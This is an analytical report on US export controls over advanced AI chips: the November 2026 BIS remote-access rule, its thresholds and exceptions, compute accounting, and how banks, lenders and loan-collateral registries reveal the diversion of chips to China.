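The presumption works well when an operator refuses to answer but poorly when the answers are false. A cloud provider can truthfully report that it checked the Singapore reseller, found Singaporean owners and received a signed statement that no restricted company would use the chips. The seller's file would look complete even if that statement were false. The duty also falls on companies that may not deal directly with the end user. According to WilmerHale, the section applies to whoever possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, and a reseller with only a bulk account has no hardware.

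The section can apply long after a sale. An operator that bought 2,000 H100s for Malaysian customers would need BIS's authorisation before letting a Beijing company use 800 of them, even if the operator took no part in the original export.

An operator also cannot avoid the section by buying a foreign-made server that contains American chips. Foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content normally fall outside the EAR under the *de minimis* rule, but a reseller or operator that knows of the prohibited use cannot rely on that rule here.

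### The exception for recommender systems

A foreign data centre may give restricted-country companies any amount of computing power without a licence if the companies use it only for commercial recommender systems and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems choose which products, videos or posts to show a user. Chinese shopping and social media companies run them on a large scale for customers abroad.

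The definition of a recommender system covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A shopping app that used the same system to recommend products and write their descriptions would lose the exception.

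Checking what a customer uses the chips for depends directly on the workload, which operators usually cannot read. An operator can ask for a written description and compare it with the pattern of use. If the customer says it recommends products to shoppers in Europe, use that rises and falls with their activity would fit. Three months of uninterrupted work on all the chips at once would fit less well, although companies have to train recommender models too. An operator could not tell from these patterns that a customer was running recommendations on most of its chips and a small text generator on the rest.

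### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies before the rule's publication on 19 November 2026 must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, but A&O Shearman describes the period as an "application window". An operator that relies on the second reading and applies in February could be too late.

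The rule does not define "significant volume" either. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to include anything above 12 million TPP, but a smaller amount might also be significant.

An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. The immediate threat may therefore be commercial, because a cloud company that cannot buy the next generation of chips will lose customers to one that can. That gives it a strong reason to comply, however a court might rule on the legal basis.

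### The older control and the 50 percent test

BIS says some of these rentals already needed a licence. Section 744.23(a)(3), which dates from the October 2023 rule, requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" that is a restricted-country company. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS says this control "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips. BIS reads "for an entity" as also covering exports on behalf of a restricted-country company that bought the chips through someone else, or that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre. A primary user uses more than 50 percent of the data centre's total computing power.

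The older control therefore depends on a share, and section 744.24 on an amount. A data centre can be subject to either, both or neither:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s used by one Beijing company | Share | Aggregate TPP | More than half (§ 744.23) | Over 12,000,000 (§ 744.24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 4.7 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | No | Yes |
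| 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 12.7 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 4.7 million | No | No |

The 50 percent test covers small data centres dedicated to one Chinese tenant but misses large ones that serve many. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 40 percent each would together use most of a site, but neither would be its main user, at least if BIS counts them separately.

Indosat's installation in Indonesia would probably be subject to both controls. If its roughly 2,300 chips are B200s, they total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. If the Shanghai start-up INF Tech uses more than half of the site's capacity, the older control applies too. BIS advises companies to voluntarily disclose violations of the older control.

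### Compute accounting

TPP measures how fast chips can work, and the threshold takes no account of how long a customer uses them. Compute accounting adds the time. The total number of operations in a job is:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips actually achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so it is well below 100 percent even in an efficient training run. Take 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the peak of an H100 with 16-bit numbers, and suppose they achieve 40 percent of it for 90 days:

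90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7,776,000 seconds

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the most advanced models if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The customer in this example has done about a thirtieth of that. To reach 10²⁶ in the same 90 days, it would need about 32,000 such chips.

A customer that rents 757 H100s stays just under the threshold in section 744.24. Over a year at the same utilisation, those chips perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as 1,000 chips perform in 90 days, but only the customer with 1,000 chips exceeds the threshold. BIS may have based the threshold on capacity because an exporter has to decide before the sale, when nobody knows how many hours the chips will run. A cloud provider that wants to know which customer could have trained the larger model still needs to add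 up the hours each customer's chips ran.

The number of chips and the hours come from the provider's bills, so they are fairly reliable. Utilisation is an estimate. In the example, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁴ at 20 percent utilisation and 4.7 × 10²⁴ at 60 percent. The total is precise enough to distinguish a large training run from a small one, but it doesn't show whether the customer trained one model, trained 50 small ones, or answered questions from a million users.

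The same figures can expose capacity that is missing from the accounts. Suppose an operator has 1,500 H100s and its bills for the quarter cover only the customer above:

Available: 1,500 × 24 hours × 90 days = 3,240,000 chip-hours

Billed: 1,000 × 24 hours × 90 days = 2,160,000 chip-hours

The auditor then asks what happened to the other 1,080,000 chip-hours. The chips may have been idle or broken, or the operator may have used them itself. An electricity meter can help show whether they were idle, since 500 busy chips draw far more power than 500 idle ones. If the servers ran at full load all quarter, the operator or someone else was using the chips.

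Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the capacity that cloud providers supply to customers and rate the method "medium" in effectiveness. Nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls, and it requires fairly intrusive access to the provider's records. Some of the figures may become easier to get in Malaysia. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would help an auditor estimate a site's total capacity and how much of it is in use. The auditor would still need the customer accounts to find out who used it.

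### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity falls outside the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that before November 2026 the controls did not stop data centres from giving restricted countries remote access to chips those countries could not import.

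The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had urged Congress to pass, would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill has not become law, and if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

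BIS's support for the bill doesn't prove that the agency lacked the power, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. The bill also aims to bring some foreign access to computing power located in the United States under export control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, whereas the rule in section 744.24 covers only data centres abroad.

BIS replies that the new control is a "logical extension" of existing ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule formally regulates the hardware, not the rental service. An American chip in Johor remains subject to the EAR, and BIS's regulations have long treated a change in its end use as a transfer. On this view, the 2009 opinion answered a different question, whether the customer receives an export when it logs in.

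That argument is strongest for new sales, where an exporter ships a controlled chip knowing what the buyer will do with it. BIS has attached end-use conditions to exports for decades. The argument is weaker for an operator that takes on a Chinese tenant years later, although the definition of a transfer helps BIS there. It is weakest for the 90-day deadline, which applies to data centres where nobody has shipped anything and the use hasn't changed, so the rule comes close to licensing a service.

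In an unusual admission, BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided about issuing the rule. The wording doesn't make the rule invalid, but a company challenging it would probably quote the sentence.

### Did the older control always apply?

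BIS's claim about the 2023 control is harder to defend than the new section, because companies could not have learned of the 50 percent test from the phrase "for an entity". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable".

BIS could have made the point in its guidance of 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that, until further notice, the guidance did not require bona fide data centre operators to stop using chips they already had. This applied only to activities consistent with the EAR, so BIS can say that the guidance never protected rentals to a Chinese main user. But an operator that read the guidance together with the 2009 opinion would reasonably have concluded that it could continue such rentals.

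BIS's best argument rests on the purpose of the 2023 rule. If a Chinese company could not own a data centre in Johor, it would be strange to let it rent all of someone else's. A Chinese group that paid a Malaysian firm to buy servers for its exclusive use looks much like a buyer. The case is less clear for an ordinary cloud company whose largest customer's share of capacity grew from 45 to 55 percent.

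These operators now have to decide whether to disclose past rentals. Disclosing means admitting conduct that BIS's own published advice had seemed to allow, but if they stay silent and BIS's reading prevails, they lose the credit that enforcement agencies usually give for disclosure. Many also have to apply for a licence by February, and will describe the same customers in the application.

### Confidential customers

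Like chip resellers, cloud providers have good reasons to keep their customers' names confidential. The AI developers who are their customers also don't want rivals to learn how much computing power they have rented. Privacy law may restrict what a provider can pass to a foreign company. Datasection may have stayed silent about Tencent for reasons like these.

The rule requires an exporter to have sufficient information about the data centre's KYC checks, including whether any customers have restricted-country owners, but it might not require a full list of names. The data centre could describe its procedure, state how many customers it checked and report the TPP available to restricted-country companies, and an independent auditor could confirm the figures from the accounts. Avellar and Grunewald propose accredited auditors for checking exporters' KYC work, and the same auditors could examine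 cloud providers. BIS may decide that a summary is not sufficient. Until it settles the question, a careful seller will probably ask for more information than it needs, and a customer that values secrecy may choose a provider that buys fewer American chips.

### Customers who use several providers

A restricted-country company can also split its work among several providers. If it rents 700 H100s from each of four unconnected providers, each supplies about 11.1 million TPP and stays below the threshold, but the company gets 2,800 chips and about 44 million TPP in total. All four providers can check their customer properly and truthfully report that they are under the threshold.

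Splitting the training of one large model across distant sites slows it down, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a hall. A company that wants to train the largest models therefore needs most of its chips in one place or at sites joined by very fast links. But it can easily split up other work, such as running smaller experiments, producing training data and answering users' questions.

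It is unclear whether the data centres become linked if the customer itself connects its four rented groups of chips to train one model. The definition concerns networks that let sites share workloads "as a unified whole", which might describe this arrangement. The providers might not know about it, since each would see only encrypted traffic going to an address that belongs to its customer.

Avellar and Grunewald's capacity audits, done one provider at a time, would miss this too. BIS could find it by collecting each provider's figures for restricted-country customers and adding them up for each ultimate parent company. The November rule doesn't require foreign data centres to routinely report these figures. For now the customer knows the full total, and perhaps so does the bank that pays all four bills.

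## What payments, loans and collateral records reveal

A Chinese company that splits its chip rentals among four cloud providers may pay them all from one account, in which case its bank knows more about its total spending than any of the providers does. But a bank that only processes payments learns much less about the chips than one that accepts them as collateral for a loan.

### What each bank sees

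If the payer's bank and the payee's bank have no accounts with each other, a correspondent bank passes the money between them, often without knowing either customer. Dollar payments between two Asian companies usually go through a correspondent bank in the United States, so an American bank can see that a company in Singapore has paid one in Malaysia, even if neither does business in the United States.

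A trade-finance bank often supports a particular sale with a letter of credit, a promise to pay the seller once the seller presents agreed documents. These may include the customer's end-use certificate and the export papers, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert* (2022). The bank checks that the papers match the letter of credit, but it doesn't inspect the goods. Most international sales don't use a letter of credit. In the American chip-smuggling cases, prosecutors mostly describe ordinary wire transfers.

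A project lender finances the building or equipping of a data centre. The loan is repaid from the rent, so the lender wants to see the customer contracts, the power supply and the lease. It also has a commercial reason to find out who is behind a customer, because a contract with a small Singapore subsidiary is worth little as security unless a richer parent company will pay.

A secured lender takes the servers as collateral, which it can seize and sell if the borrower doesn't repay. It has to be able to identify the machines, so its files may give their model, location and serial numbers. A leasing company buys the servers and rents them to the user, so it is their legal owner, although it may never have seen them.

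| Role | What it sees | What it seldom sees | When its view ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment bank | Payer, payee, amount, short reference | Chip model, location, end user | When the customer closes the account |
| Trade-finance bank | Invoice, transport papers, sometimes an end-use certificate | Whether the papers are true | When it has paid the seller |
| Project lender | Customer contracts, power and space, planned chip purchases | The customers' own customers, what the chips compute | When the borrower repays |
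| Secured lender or leasing company | Model, price, location, often serial numbers | Previous owners, remote users | When the borrower repays or returns the servers |

Most sellers can no longer track a server soon after delivery, but a lender can ask about it for years. Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* describes a five-year chip loan, which is about as long as an exporter usually has to keep its records.

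### Why a payment rarely identifies a chip

"Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction," Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, said in October 2024, according to WTTL's *BIS Issues GP 10 Guidance to Financial Institutions*. But it's hard to tell which transaction belongs to which export.

Suppose a company in Bangkok wires $7.6 million to a computer dealer in California with the reference "INV 20417". That would buy 27 servers with H100 chips at the price in the Lui indictment, or several thousand laptops. The bank can't tell which, because the field where a payer usually states the purpose has room for only 140 characters. The bank could ask for the invoice, but it can't do that for every payment, and a dishonest dealer could send a false one.

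Payments are better evidence of the real buyer than paperwork. ALX Solutions, the California company that allegedly sent chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia, received about $1 million from a company in China, and more from others in mainland China and Hong Kong. Morrison Foerster notes that none of this money came from the end users named in ALX's papers. Janford Realtor, the Florida company, allegedly received nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China while its contracts named users in Malaysia and Thailand.

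The law firm advises banks to look for payers that don't match the end user or the consignee. A bank that only processes the payment can't do this on its own because it doesn't have the shipping papers. ALX's bank could see a Chinese company paying a Californian one, which happens thousands of times a day. A bank can more easily notice when a newly founded company starts receiving large sums from abroad soon after a new export control, because it knows when the customer opened its account.

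Company names can also mislead. Nscale, a British neocloud, rented more than 2,000 B200 chips in Norway to Spring (SG), which provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The chips' aggregate TPP is at least 72 million, six times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Spring belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale's filings for a share sale in the United States didn't mention ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document listed only Spring as a significant customer. A bank that handled Spring's payments would have seen a Singapore company paying a British one.

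### Customer checks and suspicious activity reports

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires American banks to identify their customers. For most companies, a bank must also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who ultimately owns at least 25 percent of the company and one person who controls it. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, administers the law.

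The bank's ownership check identifies people, but under the chip rules a company's restricted-country status depends on where its corporate parent is headquartered. A large Chinese group may have no shareholder with 25 percent, so the form for its Singapore subsidiary could list only a manager's name. To identify a restricted-country company, the bank also has to ask for the corporate parent.

A bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction has no lawful purpose or helps someone commit a crime, including evasion of export controls. FinCEN and BIS have told banks to include key terms that make these reports easier to find. The first, FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS, covers evasion connected with Russia. In November 2023 FinCEN added FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT for evasion unrelated to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, including evasion involving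 chips for China. According to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice on SAR Filings* (2023), the bank enters the term in a particular field of the form and explains in a written account how the activity relates to export evasion.

The agencies' June 2022 alert also listed 22 red flags for banks. Several fit the chip cases well, such as a freight forwarder that appears as the final customer, a company with almost no internet presence, or a foreign party that shares an address with a listed company. Others concern luxury goods and newly acquired ships. The alert was about Russia, whose military was short of ordinary parts that thousands of firms sell, so a bank applying it to chips has to choose the relevant flags itself.

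Banks do file such reports. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice* cites a September 2023 FinCEN analysis, which found that reports filed after two alerts on Russia covered nearly $1 billion in suspicious activity. But a bank generally has 30 days to file after it detects something suspicious, and a server can be flown from Johor to Shanghai in an afternoon, so the reports are more useful for finding a smuggling network than for stopping a shipment.

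Banks' reports of suspicious payments are confidential. A bank may share a report only with certain law enforcement agencies and financial regulators. BIS is not on that list, although it may get the reports from FinCEN. The bank can't tell its customer about the report either. A server builder that has a buyer's end-user statement could therefore ship the servers without knowing that its bank had reported the buyer's payment as suspicious.

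Banks outside the United States mostly follow their own governments' rules. Singapore's banks must also report suspected crimes, but breaking an American export rule isn't in itself a crime there, so they would have to suspect something like fraud or a false declaration. A Chinese bank has even less reason to report a restricted chip.

### When a bank breaks the export rules itself

General Prohibition 10 of the Export Administration Regulations forbids anyone to finance, sell, store, move or service a controlled item if they know that a violation has happened or is about to happen. It applies to both foreign and American banks. The knowledge test is the same as for exporters, so a lender that is aware of a high probability of diversion can be liable even if it has no proof that diversion occurred. A lender trying to recover its money could also break the rule by seizing and selling a server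 it knows was smuggled.

In October 2024 BIS issued guidance to help financial institutions comply with export regulations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices* explains that the guidance covers checks on customers before a bank takes them on and regularly afterwards, reviews of transactions for red flags, and real-time screening of payments. BIS recommends only some kinds of real-time screening, which is sensible because stopping every payment to look for chips would delay a lot of ordinary trade.

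Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance* describes the guidance as apparently the first formal sign that BIS could act directly against banks, including foreign ones. FTI Consulting's *The Emerging Intersection of Export Controls and Financial Crime Compliance* (2026) says export enforcement has historically not targeted banks because regulators saw compliance as the exporter's job. So far, then, banks have responded to the threat of enforcement rather than to any large penalty.

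Crowell & Moring warns that a company may get no credit for disclosing its own violation if BIS has already learned of it from a bank's report. A data centre operator deciding whether to disclose past rentals to Chinese companies can't find out whether its bank has already reported them.

### The servers in the Shanghai registry

Some of the best public evidence of restricted chips in China comes from Chinese loan records. A lender that takes servers as collateral files a notice so that no other creditor can claim the same machines. The borrower has little reason to hide the hardware, because American export rules aren't Chinese law and the lender wants to know what it is getting.

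Reuters examined dozens of filings in a registry run by China's central bank, as reported in The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*. The filings list up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million, and $31 million of networking equipment. Corporate records connect the borrowers to relatives and business associates of Alice Huang, who founded Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says she left the company in August 2025.

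Up to 512 of the 764 were servers that Century Litong, a cloud company and Nvidia partner, leased in five deals between May and December 2024. According to the filings, most were at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a large data centre in Shanghai. An arm of AVIC, a state-backed aviation and defence group, financed one batch of 128. The other 252 were "modules" that a related company in Wuhu pledged to Ping An Bank in April 2026 for a $70 million loan.

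The filings that Reuters describes don't name the chips, but one gives a clue. It describes 128 servers with eight processors each and a total computing power of "989 PFLOPs", or 989 × 10¹⁵ operations per second:

128 × 8 = 1,024 chips

989 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.97 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip

That is almost exactly the peak rate of an H100 with 16-bit numbers. The H200 and the H800 have the same peak rate, so the figure fits all three chips. The chip model matters because Nvidia designed the H800 for China and could sell it there without a licence until late 2023. A Chinese company could have lawfully imported H800 servers in 2023 and leased them in 2024.

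The 128 servers in the AVIC deal were valued at $57 million, or about $445,000 each, while Greg Lui allegedly paid $282,000 for each H100 server in January 2024. A smuggler's markup would explain the difference, but so might taxes, installation or a borrower overstating the value of the collateral.

An inventory for the Shanghai site also listed more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 cards, which link servers into a cluster. An eight-chip server typically uses eight to ten of them, so this would be enough for at least 1,000 servers, about twice the number in Century Litong's leases. The cards also work with chips that are legal in China, so they are better evidence of the site's size than of smuggling.

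Tencent owns about 10 percent of the gaming company that developed the site. A Tencent spokesperson said Tencent had never owned or operated the project or had any commercial relationship with Megaspeed. Reuters found no evidence that Tencent bought, rented or ran these servers.

### From a serial number to the first buyer

Bloomberg extended the search using filings that contained serial numbers. In November 2026 Shanghai Shuoyao pledged hardware at the same site to Shanghai Innovation Bank as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the filing included a rack's serial number. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* explains how the reporters traced it.

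The reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which showed that the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte had made the machine. The database also gave a model name, which matched Gigabyte's version of the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. The reporters sent the number to Gigabyte and asked who had bought the rack and when. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy, and said it complied with applicable laws. The reporters could not trace the rack any further, although Gigabyte presumably has the buyer's name in its sales records.

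The $14 million loan seems too large for one rack. Megaspeed's imports into Malaysia cost about $44,900 per GB300 chip, which would put a rack at about $3.2 million, less than a quarter of the loan. Shuoyao may have pledged other equipment too, or the rack may cost far more in China.

The reporters traced 22 Dell servers with H800 chips as far as their first buyer. These servers were among 193, worth about $73 million, that served as collateral for loans at the Shanghai site. ServerNews lists the others as 52 from Super Micro with H100 or H200 chips and 119 from Gigabyte whose configuration the reporters couldn't establish. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*, a person familiar with Dell's sales checked the serial numbers and confirmed that Dell had sold the Dell servers to Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company that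 was an official Nvidia cloud partner.

Dell says it stopped selling to and supporting Aperia in February 2025 "due to unauthorized diversion concerns". That month, Singapore authorities arrested Aperia's chief executive on charges of defrauding server suppliers. He has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing. Super Micro says it didn't sell servers to the Chinese companies connected with the site.

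Shanghai Kezhan, another company at the site, told a lender that it had 32 servers with H200 chips. The model names began with Gigabyte's prefix, but the filing gave no serial numbers, so the servers could not be looked up.

| Step | GB300 rack | 22 Dell servers | 32 H200 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | In the loan filing | In the loan filing | Missing |
| Builder | Gigabyte, from the warranty database | Dell | Probably Gigabyte, from the model name |
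| First buyer | Gigabyte wouldn't say | Aperia, confirmed by a person familiar with the sale | Unknown |
| Route to Shanghai | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A customs record offers a possible lead on Shanghai Kezhan. In May 2025 the company received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs document called the goods "storage chassis" but gave the product code for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, which is far too much for a storage chassis and close to the price of an H100 server. At that price the shipment contained about 42 units, which doesn't match the 32 servers, and nothing in the public record connects the two.

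### What the filings leave unproved

A loan filing is better evidence than an end-user statement because the lender loses money if the filing is wrong. It can still be false, since a borrower can exaggerate a server's model, pledge the same machine twice or copy a serial number from elsewhere. The warranty database shows that Gigabyte made a rack with that number, but only a physical inspection could confirm that the rack is in Shanghai. Reuters also notes that its dollar figures are the values of assets in financing deals, which are not necessarily separate purchases.

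Even if every entry is accurate, the filings don't show how or when the servers entered China, or whether anyone had a licence. The GB300 rack is the strongest evidence of a violation, because shipping Blackwell chips to China without a licence has always been illegal, and President Trump has said he doesn't want them to go there. The transfer of the Dell servers may have been legal if Dell delivered them to Aperia before the H800 restriction took effect in late 2023 and Aperia passed them on at once. Investigators would need the delivery date and the customs records from Singapore and Shanghai.

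The filings don't establish who was responsible either. Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site. But in a 2024 presentation to investors, Megaspeed used a picture of the site to show what it called its largest data centre, in an unnamed country. Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed in "ordinary commercial cooperation". It is also unclear whether Alice Huang had any part in the transfer of the Dell servers.

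The filings cover only hardware that someone borrowed against, so they give a minimum. According to ServerNews, one company in the group bought $112 million worth of "computing servers" for the site in May and June 2024, which is more than the value of all 193 pledged machines. A company that bought its servers with cash would not appear in the registry.

Megaspeed's own financial records include large sums and named counterparties, but they don't identify who would use the computing systems or show that anyone shipped them to China. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes equipment orders, deposits and loans, including a $2.12 billion deposit from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, for 615 systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems. Both work out at about $3.45 million a system, close to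 the price of a 72-chip rack. Washington blacklisted Apex on 23 November 2026. Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex never diverted chips.

### The $2.8 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres

The lenders in Shanghai apparently knew what they were lending against, while large American banks lent to Southeast Asia's data centre industry with less direct contact with the chips. Lindberg's *AI advancements turn Asian data centres into magnets for loan deals* reported that Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, obtained a $2.8 billion loan for its Malaysian operations in March 2025. JPMorgan and Citigroup were among the lenders. Bridge did business with Megaspeed, and The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks* presents the loan as a failure to see the danger.

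When the banks made the loan, Megaspeed was not yet on the Commerce Department's blacklist or Nvidia's internal no-sell list. The banks lent to Bridge, and Megaspeed was Bridge's customer. If the banks had asked who rented Megaspeed's chips, they might have learned that Alibaba rented computing power from it in Malaysia. Lawyers generally thought such rentals were legal then.

The banks could later have checked for a discrepancy by comparing the power Megaspeed leased with the chips it bought. The 17,544 GB300 chips that Megaspeed imported in November 2025, when it was already on Nvidia's no-sell list, would fill about 244 racks and, at roughly 135 kilowatts a rack, need about 33 megawatts before cooling. A project lender can see how much power its borrower has leased to each customer, which Nvidia normally can't. If Megaspeed had leased much less than 33 megawatts from all its landlords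 together, some of the chips had to be somewhere else. But Bridge's lenders would have seen only the power leased from Bridge, and they had no list of Megaspeed's purchases to compare it with.

### How lenders changed their terms in November 2026

Banks had begun to protect themselves before the new rule. GMI Cloud, an Nvidia partner, wanted to borrow $300 million to buy chips for a data centre in Thailand that would serve Tencent. The draft terms would have required early repayment in full if the United States added Tencent to a list of restricted parties, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*. Such a term is called a covenant, a promise whose breach gives the lender rights against the borrower. Other lenders had asked for larger upfront payments and high fees if a Chinese customer left.

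BIS announced the rule on 16 November. Within two days, Bloomberg reported that Citigroup and JPMorgan had added terms on chip exports to a planned $6.6 billion loan for Bridge (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*). Other lenders have delayed that loan while they make further checks. Five lenders stopped work on a $480 million loan to Aolani, a Singapore neocloud that wanted to buy chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia. The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* reports that some bankers privately called the deal dead. Aolani says it is working with regulators and its banks to comply.

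Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks have asked existing data centre clients to say who uses their chips and to prove that they follow the new rules, according to NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips*. Standard loan terms already include a promise to obey the law, so some borrowers with older loans may be in breach. One of the banks, OCBC, expects no serious problems because most of its data centre lending is to large American cloud companies.

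The strictest new loan term is a licence check. Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters that lenders may refuse to release money for chips until the borrower shows an American licence (The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*). This check is hard to evade if the lender confirms the licence with BIS or the exporter, and it applies when the borrower most needs the bank. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises lenders to go further by checking customers before they lend and treating an export violation as a default.

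A default clause may be less useful than it sounds. Once a bank has paid out a loan, calling it in can bankrupt the borrower and leave the bank with servers it may not be allowed to sell, so the bank has a reason not to look too closely. The borrower also has more to lose by admitting that a restricted company has taken over a customer. A condition that applies before the loan is paid out avoids this problem.

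### Lawful projects that lose their loans

Banks can also refuse customers who have done nothing wrong, because turning away a whole class of borrowers is cheaper than investigating each one. The clearest case so far is Zankore, an Indonesian AI company that signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September 2026 to buy Nvidia chips. Its customers are American financial technology firms, and bankers regarded the deal as fairly safe. It still needs a licence, because the exemption from the new rule depends on where the recipient of the chips is headquartered, not on who uses them.

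The lead banks have been unable to finish syndicating the loan (selling shares of it to other lenders), and Zankore hasn't drawn any of the money. Hindustan Times reports that the lead banks need clearance from BIS, through outside lawyers, before they can resume work. The rule requires licenses for exports, not loans, so the clearance is probably a precaution against liability under General Prohibition 10.

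Zankore is weaker evidence of overreaction than it first appears. The banks had meant to finish the financing by the end of October, more than two weeks before BIS announced the rule. Zankore had not approved the final financial model, and Nvidia had not settled the terms of its promise to buy unsold computing power. Indosat, one of the project's developers, also owns the chips that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech arranged to use, so the lenders had some reason to ask whether the project's chips would serve only American customers.

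Most of the other stalled deals have Chinese tenants. Those projects may now need a licence, so a bank that waits for one is not refusing a lawful customer. Some tenants might fall under the exception for recommender systems, but lenders can't tell what the chips compute any better than operators can. PaleBlueDot, an American neocloud, is seeking about $600 million for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. South Korea isn't one of the five countries where the November rule requires a licence by destination, but lenders are asking whether the project needs one anyway. The answer depends mainly on how much computing power Xiaohongshu would get and what it would use it for.

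It's too early to measure the damage. The evidence consists mostly of anonymous accounts from the first weeks after the rule, when technology shares were also falling and Nvidia was in trouble over its own compliance. Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres in 2026 up to 2 December, 45 percent more than in 2025, but nearly all of that came before the rule. Natixis, a French bank, counts $3.6 billion of loans to projects with Chinese owners and tenants among the $48 billion that banks have lent to Southeast Asian data centres since 2023. Its definition must be narrow, which makes the share at risk look small. Bridge's $2.8 billion loan and the $3.4 billion one that its rival DayOne sought in 2025 come to $6.2 billion, and both companies rent to ByteDance.

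Ben Kostrzewa, a trade lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, thinks the delay could be "a good pause" after a frothy period, according to NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*. A pause is reasonable for a bank that had been lending against rent from Chinese customers without asking about export rules. The delay costs borrowers who would have passed the check more. Purush points out an operator that loses a customer may still have to pay for reserved power, construction and loan interest.

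Small neoclouds are likely to suffer most. At Zankore's margin of 3.3 percentage points over the benchmark rate, a $3.1 billion loan brings its lenders about $102 million a year before costs, while a $20 million loan brings in $660,000. If the lawyers and checks cost a few hundred thousand dollars, a bank may decline the smaller loan even if it doesn't suspect the borrower of anything. BIS could lower that cost by giving lenders a quick way to confirm that a licence is genuine and which chips, site and customers it covers.

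## How governments license, inspect and enforce

A lender that wants to know whether an export licence is genuine has to ask BIS or the exporter, because American law keeps licence applications confidential. BIS can also obtain most of the records that sellers, shippers, banks and cloud providers hold separately, so it has the best chance of noticing when those records conflict.

### Records that only a government can combine

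| Record | What it adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Declared buyer, site and use, sometimes the remote users | Covers only sales that need a licence |
| Export filing | Goods, value and date of each departure from the United States | Misses shipments between foreign countries |
| Suspicious activity report | Who paid | Rarely identifies a chip |
| Intelligence | Hidden owners and intentions | Agencies may not allow its use in public or in court |
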